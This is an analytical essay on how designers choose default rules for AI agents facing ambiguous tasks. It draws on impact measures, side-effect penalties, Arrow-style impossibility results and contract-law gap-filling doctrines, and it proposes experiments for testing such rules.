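A designer could also choose the rule by the kind of task, using fewest side effects for anything to do with access and fewest edits for ordinary changes to code. The agent would then choose option 2 if it classified the task as a matter of access. But the settings are also text in a file, so the agent might classify the task as an edit and choose option 1.

In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences*, Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian (2025) give the example of a car that prioritizes pedestrian safety in busy urban areas, travel time on the highway and smooth road surfaces in construction zones. A city road can also be a construction zone, so the designer has to rank the domains too.

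Plans that work separately can also fail when an agent combines them, because one may lead it back to where another started. In the sales example, a security routine might replace the shared line with a six-line exception each night, and a tidying routine might then change it back. Rustagi and colleagues check whether the agent can still reach its goal from every state. If it can't, their algorithm recalculates the plans for the lower-ranked domains while keeping those for the higher-ranked ones fixed. If nobody has specified which domain applies where, the algorithm infers this from examples of expert behaviour, which are again evidence about what people want.

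Ranking domains may be unavoidable, since even domains that don't overlap can produce a contradiction. Doyle and Wellman explain this with a result by the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose the agent doesn't know which sales job the author means and has four possible policies. A and B would fix the test system, and C and D the live system:

| Policy | System | Lines edited | Pairs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
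| A | Test | 2 | 4 |
| B | Test | 3 | 1 |
| C | Live | 4 | 2 |
| D | Live | 1 | 3 |

For the test system, the agent prefers the policy that needs fewer edits, so it prefers A to B. For the live system, it prefers the policy with fewer side effects, so it prefers C to D. When it compares a policy for one system with a policy for the other, it follows the rules only where they agree. B needs fewer edits and has fewer side effects than C, and D has fewer of both than A. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, so whichever policy it is about to install, it prefers another.

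### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Doyle and Wellman also adapted a famous theorem about voting by the economist Kenneth Arrow. They wanted to know whether a general method could combine different principles of default reasoning, including circumscription, into one. Each principle ranks the possible conclusions, and the method has to turn those rankings into an overall one. They proposed five conditions:

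- The method works for any set of individual rankings, and the overall ranking never goes round in a circle.
- If at least one principle ranks X above Y and none ranks Y above X, the overall ranking puts X above Y.
- The overall ranking of X and Y depends only on how the principles rank those two.
- If any principle compares X and Y, the overall ranking compares them too, although it may call them equal.
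- No single principle always gets its way.

They proved that no method meets all five when there are at least three things to rank. A method that meets the first four must have a dictator, a principle that always prevails, and in practice this leads to a strict priority order. *Operators and Laws for Combining Preference Relations* similarly concludes that only the lexicographic rule satisfies natural conditions like Arrow's.

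The theorem applies to default rules that only rank solutions. The other methods avoid it, but each gives something up. A weighted sum uses amounts as well as rankings. Doyle and Wellman point out that this requires a way to compare one principle's amounts with another's, so a designer who uses a weighted sum must decide how many lines a changed pair is worth. Dividing by the largest value breaks the third condition, as option 3 showed. Domain rules produced a circular ranking in the example with four policies.

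Acting only when the default rules agree gives up the fourth condition, since it leaves some pairs of solutions uncompared. Endriss and Grandi (2016) show in *Graph Aggregation* that, when rankings of three or more things can have such gaps, the methods that satisfy conditions much like Doyle and Wellman's other requirements are exactly those in which a fixed group decides and every member has to agree. The designer still has to choose the group, and choosing only one member makes that member a dictator.

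The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, and it assumes that the rules could produce any combination of rankings. If short edits nearly always had narrow effects, a method that failed only on the exceptions might be good enough. Doyle and Wellman acknowledge that a designer may have to accept some irrational results, but they think a sensible compromise requires estimates of how often each conflict occurs and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

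The main objection to priority orders is practical, since a designer has to anticipate nearly every conflict beforehand and may have to reconsider the whole order when adding a rule. People often deal with a troublesome case by putting a new rule at the top, as some did with the Yale shooting problem, but that rule can then override the old ones in cases nobody has checked.

### Can a designer justify an order without appealing to what authors want?

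One argument for putting side effects before edits doesn't require guessing what a particular author wants. Too much access is harder to notice than too little. If an agent grants too little, the job fails again and someone complains, but if it grants too much, everything seems to work. Shen and colleagues note that users rarely complain about having excessive permissions, and that administrators may discover them only after an attacker has used them. An administrator can also grant more access later, but can't undo someone having read a file.

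Choosing the six-line exception assumes that unwanted access matters more than tidy settings. If the ten files are canteen menus, the exception is just clutter. A designer who prefers short edits could also argue that long settings hide mistakes, including mistakes about access. To choose between these arguments, somebody has to decide which mistakes are worse, and that depends on what people care about, even if it doesn't depend on this author.

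Anyone who accepts both rules can discard option 3 without deciding how lines compare with permissions, because option 1 is clearly better. A designer can probably justify this kind of elimination without appealing to what authors usually want, but probably can't justify a complete order that way.

### Measuring how often the rules conflict

Nobody seems to have measured how often the four rules disagree on ordinary tasks. The problems that Shen and colleagues collected would be a convenient place to start, because they reproduced 112 real cases on eight kinds of software. An experiment could work like this:

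1. The researchers decide how to measure edits, side effects and permissiveness before they see any results.
2. For each case, they generate every fix up to a certain length and test whether it solves the problem.
3. They apply each rule separately and record how often the choices differ.
4. They reverse the priority order, and make λ ten times larger and smaller, to see how many choices change.
5. Where the rules disagree, administrators who know the system but not which rule chose each fix say which ones they would accept.

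To test refusal, the researchers would also need clear and ambiguous versions of each request. They should add a random sample of routine requests, because the existing cases come from mailing lists and forums, where people mostly ask about problems they couldn't solve themselves.

If the rules disagreed on only 2% of routine requests, a designer could send those requests to a person and hardly worry about the order of the rules. At 40%, sending every conflict to a person would interrupt people too often, and the order or weights of the rules would determine much of what the system did.

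## Whether choosing a default is itself a model of human intent

Designers have to choose the order of the rules, the baseline, the units and the weights. Critics argue that these choices build a crude model of human intent into a default rule in advance.

Rohin Shah's version of this charge concerns impact measures, which are formulas for how much an agent changes the world. Ideally, an impact measure would have three properties:

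- Objectivity: it doesn't depend on human values.
- Safety: it prevents every catastrophe.
- Usefulness: it still lets the machine do useful work.

Shah thinks it is hard for a measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. Objectivity and safety are easy to combine. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 point from its task and 0 from doing nothing, and it loses 2 points for doing anything else. Acting then leaves the agent with at most −1, so it never acts. With no penalty, the measure is objective and useful but not safe.

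Shah illustrates the conflict with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Suppose people had valued human superiority at Go so much that losing it would be a catastrophe. A safe measure would then have to stop AlphaGo from winning, while in our world a useful measure should let it win. AlphaGo makes the same moves on the same board in both worlds, so a measure that doesn't depend on human values must give the same result in both.

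Alexander Turner replied that a low-impact program could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it later, for instance by switching it off. Only people who couldn't bear a single defeat would lose something permanently, and Turner doubted that human goals have that form. Shah accepted that the example was extreme. But Turner's reply depends on what human goals are like, because keeping options open would protect people much less if many of their goals had the form "this must never happen".

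In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan raised a similar problem with weather. A butterfly flapping its wings may change all the weather on Earth a year later, but people wouldn't call that a side effect, as they would if an agent deliberately steered a hurricane into a major city. Filan asked what distinguishes the two cases, except that people care about one and not the other.

Krakovna agreed with Shah that a useful measure probably can't be independent of human values, but didn't think independence was very important. Designers can put information about preferences into the terms that describe the world, or into weights on the options an agent should preserve. If a measure needs that information, it may be no easier to build than a system that learns human values in general. Krakovna was unsure about this, but suggested that a separate term for low impact would at least make the agent's reward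 easier to interpret.

### The bucket of water

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) tried to define a general concept of low impact that would keep even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal from changing the world much. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) argued that no such measure can do entirely without human preferences.

In Armstrong's thought experiment, a robot has to cross a shallow pool with a bucket of water standing in front of it. The fastest way is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. Whether the robot can undo the spill depends on what people want from the water:

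| What people care about | What it takes to undo the spill |
|---|---|
| Having roughly that much water | Dipping the bucket in the pool |
| The exact balance of salts | A lot of difficult work |
| The exact molecules | Nothing would work |

It could be just a bucket of water, but someone could have balanced its salts for an industrial process, or it could be left over from the last bath of somebody's beloved husband.

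Suppose the robot loses 5 points by going around the bucket. A measure based only on the water gives the same penalty for spilling it in all three cases. If the penalty is above 5, the robot always goes around, and if it is below 5, the robot always kicks the bucket over. No penalty makes the robot kick over the ordinary water but go around the bath water.

Turner answered that the robot can go around the bucket, which is sensible when there is only one. But almost everything a robot does destroys something that somebody could treasure, so Armstrong thinks a robot that avoided every such loss would do nothing. Sometimes the robot also has to kick the bucket, for example to reach a fire at the other end of the pool and put it out. Krakovna suggested setting a low penalty weight in such cases. This would work, but whoever sets the weight has decided that putting out the fire matters more than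 keeping the water.

The industrial water is an easier case than it looks. One of Armstrong's readers imagined that the wrong balance of salts would make a nuclear reactor explode. A measure that includes sufficiently distant consequences would then show a large physical difference between spilling that water and spilling ordinary water, without any information about what people value. Another reader noted that if the mixture is expensive to replace, losing it makes many goals harder to achieve, so attainable utility should give a larger penalty.

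Neither idea helps with the bath water, because spilling it causes no explosion and nobody would pay much for a replacement. A rule could in principle take the owner's memories into account, since they are part of the state of the world, but it would then have to represent what a particular person is attached to, and that person may not be the author of the task.

Other cases require knowledge of people in general. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, by Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and gets a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction releases a tonne of poison and another releases three tonnes of oxygen, the penalty favours the first. A very high penalty weight would shut the plant down, and a lower one would still favour the reaction that releases poison. The designer has to tell the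 system which substances are toxic to people, but doesn't need to know anything about the plant's owner.

In the discussion under the post, Armstrong settled on the view that low impact requires some human preferences but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. Krakovna had similarly suggested that an impact measure is worthwhile as long as it needs less information about preferences than learning human values in general does.

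### Preferences already built into the world

Shah and colleagues inferred preferences from places that people had already arranged to suit themselves. The same idea explains why default rules often work without explicit information about preferences. In such a place, an agent that acts is more likely to spoil things than one that doesn't. It is therefore sensible to compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, but only because the place already reflected people's preferences before the agent arrived.

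In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot sees a pristine carpet and infers that it should keep off, because people must have been avoiding it. A robot that followed the minimal-change rule would also keep off if footprints counted as a change, without inferring anything.

An undisturbed place is better evidence of what people don't want than of what they do. Shah and colleagues varied how long their algorithm assumed Alice had been living in a room. When the assumed time was too long, the algorithm still learned what to avoid, since a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence that Alice was being careful. But it got worse at learning that Alice wanted apples, because someone who picks only two apples in 100 steps can't want them very much. This may be why conservative rules are better at preventing damage than at finding out what else an author would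 like.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* makes it possible to put a number on what a rule borrows. The paper describes a grid of 48 by 48 squares, each standing for a state of the world. People most want the world to be at one randomly chosen square and most want to avoid another. They have already moved the world close to the square they want, and without an agent they tend to keep moving it closer. A reward counts for 10% less with each step into the future. The expected value to people is:

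| What happens to the world | Value |
|---|---|
| It moves without any connection to what people want | 0 |
| It stays where people had put it | about 4.1 |
| People carry on without the agent | about 7.8 |

An agent that froze the world would preserve the 4.1, and an agent that never interfered would preserve all 7.8. Neither would need to know which square people wanted. An inaction baseline also protects what people are still doing, which is another reason to prefer it to the starting state.

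The values reverse if the world starts close to the square that people want to avoid and their own activity tends to make things worse. The paper calls this case contrived, which seems fair for humanity as a whole but less so for a single author. A tenant may live among furniture that a landlord chose, and a programmer may inherit a project from someone with very different habits. In these cases, minimal change protects the preferences of the landlord or the earlier programmer, who may not be the person the agent works for.

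Some features of the world suit people even though nobody arranged them. For example, people want oxygen in the air because they evolved to breathe it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm wouldn't learn this preference, since it looks for things that people brought about. A rule against large changes to the atmosphere would still protect the oxygen.

### Would aliens choose the same rule?

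Even if a default rule borrows preferences from the world, designers may not need human values to choose it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, imagines aliens with very different minds trying to build a machine that avoids big effects. It seems easy to imagine them finding a measure we would also consider safe. If so, the measure can't depend much on specifically human values.

Yudkowsky's reason is that a simple quantity might set an upper limit on a complicated one:

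impact on everything people care about ≤ impact on everything

If the right-hand side is small, so is the left, whatever people care about. Nobody has to list human values to use the limit.

Every action affects everything a little. Yudkowsky calculates that a one-gram mass on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared. Because weather is chaotic, a sneeze can eventually shift a huge number of atoms. A measure that counted all these effects would classify every action as high impact and so fail Shah's test of usefulness. Yudkowsky therefore suggests counting only something like the causal processes worth modelling on a large scale.

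But a measure that ignores small effects no longer protects the small things that people treasure. Aliens would presumably notice a missing ocean, but they would have no reason to notice the missing bath water. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore quite persuasive for catastrophes, which the side-effect rule was originally meant to prevent, but much weaker for everyday tasks. Even for catastrophes, Yudkowsky described a safe measure as an open problem, since it must catch every dangerous strategy without raising so many alarms that nothing passes.

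Preserving options, as the future-tasks method does, is another way to rely less on values. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of DeepMind research, suggests that this may be more feasible than guaranteeing that an agent learns the right goal. Turner told AXRP (2021) that the original idea was an agent that could produce a good outcome without knowing the true human goal. Preserving options needs no model of a particular author, but someone still has to list the options. If every arrangement of molecules gets equal weight, the bath water matters no more than any puddle unless a person gives it extra weight.

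### Choices that designers make beforehand

Defenders of default rules can also concede that designers use their own judgement, but argue that this differs in three main ways from having a machine represent people while it runs.

A fixed rule contains very little information about people. In their 2018 experiments on side effects, Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines, three measures and eight penalty weights, or 72 combinations ignoring variants. Choosing one of them conveys at most log₂ 72, or about 6.2, bits of information about what the designers wanted. This counts only the final choice. The rule's vocabulary may contribute far more, since people decide which objects and states the rule can refer to, but that information is about people's categories in general and doesn't change with the author.

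A fixed rule is also easier to inspect than an inferred purpose. Krakovna's point about interpretability supports this, although it was about a measure that might itself be learned from preferences.

Finally, the rule alone does not help a system manipulate people, because a penalty on broken vases contains no predictions of how they will react. But a language model that follows the rule can still make such predictions.

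None of these replies completely removes people from the picture, but they remove different parts of it. The table compares what each would still require under the three senses of "author model":

| Reply | Model of this author | Model of people in general | Designers' judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone would notice very large effects | No | No | To decide which effects are too small to count |
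| Preserve options instead of inferring goals | No | Only if the options or weights come from people's goals | To list the options |
| Designers fix the rule beforehand | No | Not in the rule, though the solver may have one | To choose everything in the rule |

Choosing a default is therefore a model of human intent if the term includes the designers' judgement, but not if the running system itself must represent what its author wants. The chemical plant is an intermediate case, because a fixed list of poisons is a crude model of human bodies but can't be used to infer what the owner is thinking.

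### How courts fill gaps

Contract law has a developed version of this debate, because courts have to fill gaps in agreements between people they know little about. They can use a majoritarian default, which is the term most parties would have wanted, or a penalty default, which is a term at least one party would dislike. A penalty default gives that party a reason to say what it wants beforehand. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner developed the idea of penalty defaults in 1989.

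The standard example of a penalty default comes from *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A mill had to stay closed because a carrier was late delivering a broken shaft for replacement. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits, since the carrier had no reason to expect such a loss. Under this rule, customers who would lose an unusual amount from a delay have a reason to tell the carrier.

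Legal scholars disagree about how well the idea describes the law. Adler, in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, argues that the theory wrongly assumes the losses are certain, when they are a matter of chance. In Florida State University Law Review's *Volume 33, Issue 3* (2006), Eric Posner denies that contract law has any penalty defaults, while Ayres insists that it does and should.

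Stone, in *Democratic Defaults*, supports majoritarian defaults but doesn't treat them as guesses about what the parties wanted. If a sales contract gives no price, American commercial law sets a reasonable price at the time of delivery. Stone considers this a fair starting point for negotiation in a competitive market because it suits typical parties, whether or not the parties to a particular contract would have agreed to it. Two judges could therefore apply the same default, one as a prediction of intent and the other as a neutral baseline. A designer could also defend a default of minimal change on either ground.

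The choice of default still depends on how varied the parties are. If a wrong result is 20 times as bad as having to restate the task, a default is worth applying only if it suits at least 95% of authors. Similarly, the legal scholars Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott argue that to design a good compromise for contracts, a lawmaker has to know a lot about what different parties prefer and what it costs them to write their own terms.

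### Which kind of default each rule resembles

Minimal change is the closest to a majoritarian default. Most people who ask for a small repair want everything else left alone, and those who want a large reorganization can say so. The rule fails for a different population, such as authors who have just inherited a project they dislike.

A rule of causing the fewest side effects is partly majoritarian, since most authors don't want their vases broken. But side effects often harm people who had no part in setting the task. Most factory owners might be happy to save money by polluting a river, and a rule based on their preferences would let them. Where the side-effects rule protects outsiders, it is more like a mandatory law that the parties can't agree to ignore.

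The weakest-solution rule resembles a court that leaves a gap for the parties to settle later. The museum's staff can still decide whether to lock the storeroom during the day. The rule doesn't depend on what most museums want, though it assumes that the staff would rather decide for themselves. But when a solver applies the rule to what it must achieve, the author may get almost nothing. This result is as unwelcome as a penalty default, but it doesn't prompt the author to say more, because the solver reports success.

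Refusal is the conservative rule most like a penalty default. If a sales contract doesn't state a quantity, courts usually decline to enforce it, which forces the parties to agree on one. Some economists see this as a penalty for leaving the quantity out, but Stone sees it as a way to avoid imposing the court's own view. Either description could fit a machine that refuses an ambiguous request.

Stone also points out that refusing to enforce a contract is neutral only in that the court doesn't choose the missing term. The refusal still leaves the parties without a contract, which both may have been trying to avoid. In *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916), an employer had promised an architect a raise and a "fair share" of the profits. Most of the judges thought this too vague to enforce. Judge Cardozo, dissenting, would have upheld the contract and awarded the wage without the share. In *Oglebay Norton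 v. Armco*, the pricing method in a very long-term shipping contract had broken down. The court set prices for past seasons and ordered the companies to negotiate later ones, because they had clearly meant to keep working together.

The same distinction could help with tasks. If every reading of a request requires a backup, an agent can make the backup and then stop, even if it doesn't know which files to delete. This is less strict than refusing the whole task, and the agent still doesn't have to guess which reading the author meant.

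Penalty defaults draw out information only from someone who has it and knows that staying silent will lead to a worse outcome for them. This limitation matters even more for machines. The shop owner who asked for a payment module didn't know that the timed-out payments had gone through, so a refusal wouldn't have prompted the owner to say so.

### Testing a rule on unfamiliar authors

A rule could work well in every published experiment because its designers chose tasks for people like themselves. To show that it works for others, someone has to test it on people whose wishes did not influence its design.

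Hubinger's *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* suggests a possible measure. It concerns whether a procedure for pursuing goals helps some goals more than others. For each goal y, one calculates how much better the procedure does than inaction, and then takes the standard deviation of the results:

N = standard deviation over y of [value for y with the procedure − value for y with no action]

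A low N means that the procedure helps all the goals about equally. With groups of authors in place of goals, the same calculation can compare default rules. Here are three invented rules and the average gain that each gives to three groups:

| Rule | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Q | 12 | 6 | −3 | 5 | about 6.2 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

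P and Q have the same average, but Q leaves the third group worse off than if the machine had done nothing. A rule of never acting treats every group equally but helps none of them, so a test has to report the gains as well as N. One reader of Hubinger noted that no procedure can help someone who wants a perpetual motion machine, so including impossible goals would make even a fair procedure look biased.

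A more direct experiment would test whether a rule works only because it borrows from people who have already arranged the world:

1. The designers fix the rule completely, including its vocabulary, baseline and weights.
2. Other researchers recruit authors from groups that the designers never studied.
3. Each author sets similar tasks in a place they arranged themselves, in a place that someone else arranged and in a place that the researchers arranged at random.
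4. Before any machine runs, the authors and anyone else affected record which changes they would accept.
5. The researchers compare the rule with a literal solver and with doing nothing, counting both completed tasks and serious harm.

If the rule does much better than a literal solver only in places the authors arranged themselves, it probably relies on their preferences. If its advantage persists elsewhere, it must protect something more general, such as the ability to undo mistakes. The strongest evidence that it works for unfamiliar authors would be useful results and little serious harm in every group, including in places somebody else arranged.

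The groups would have to be fairly large. If 300 independent tasks from one group produced no serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That might be acceptable for a tool that tidies documents but not for one that manages a hospital's records.
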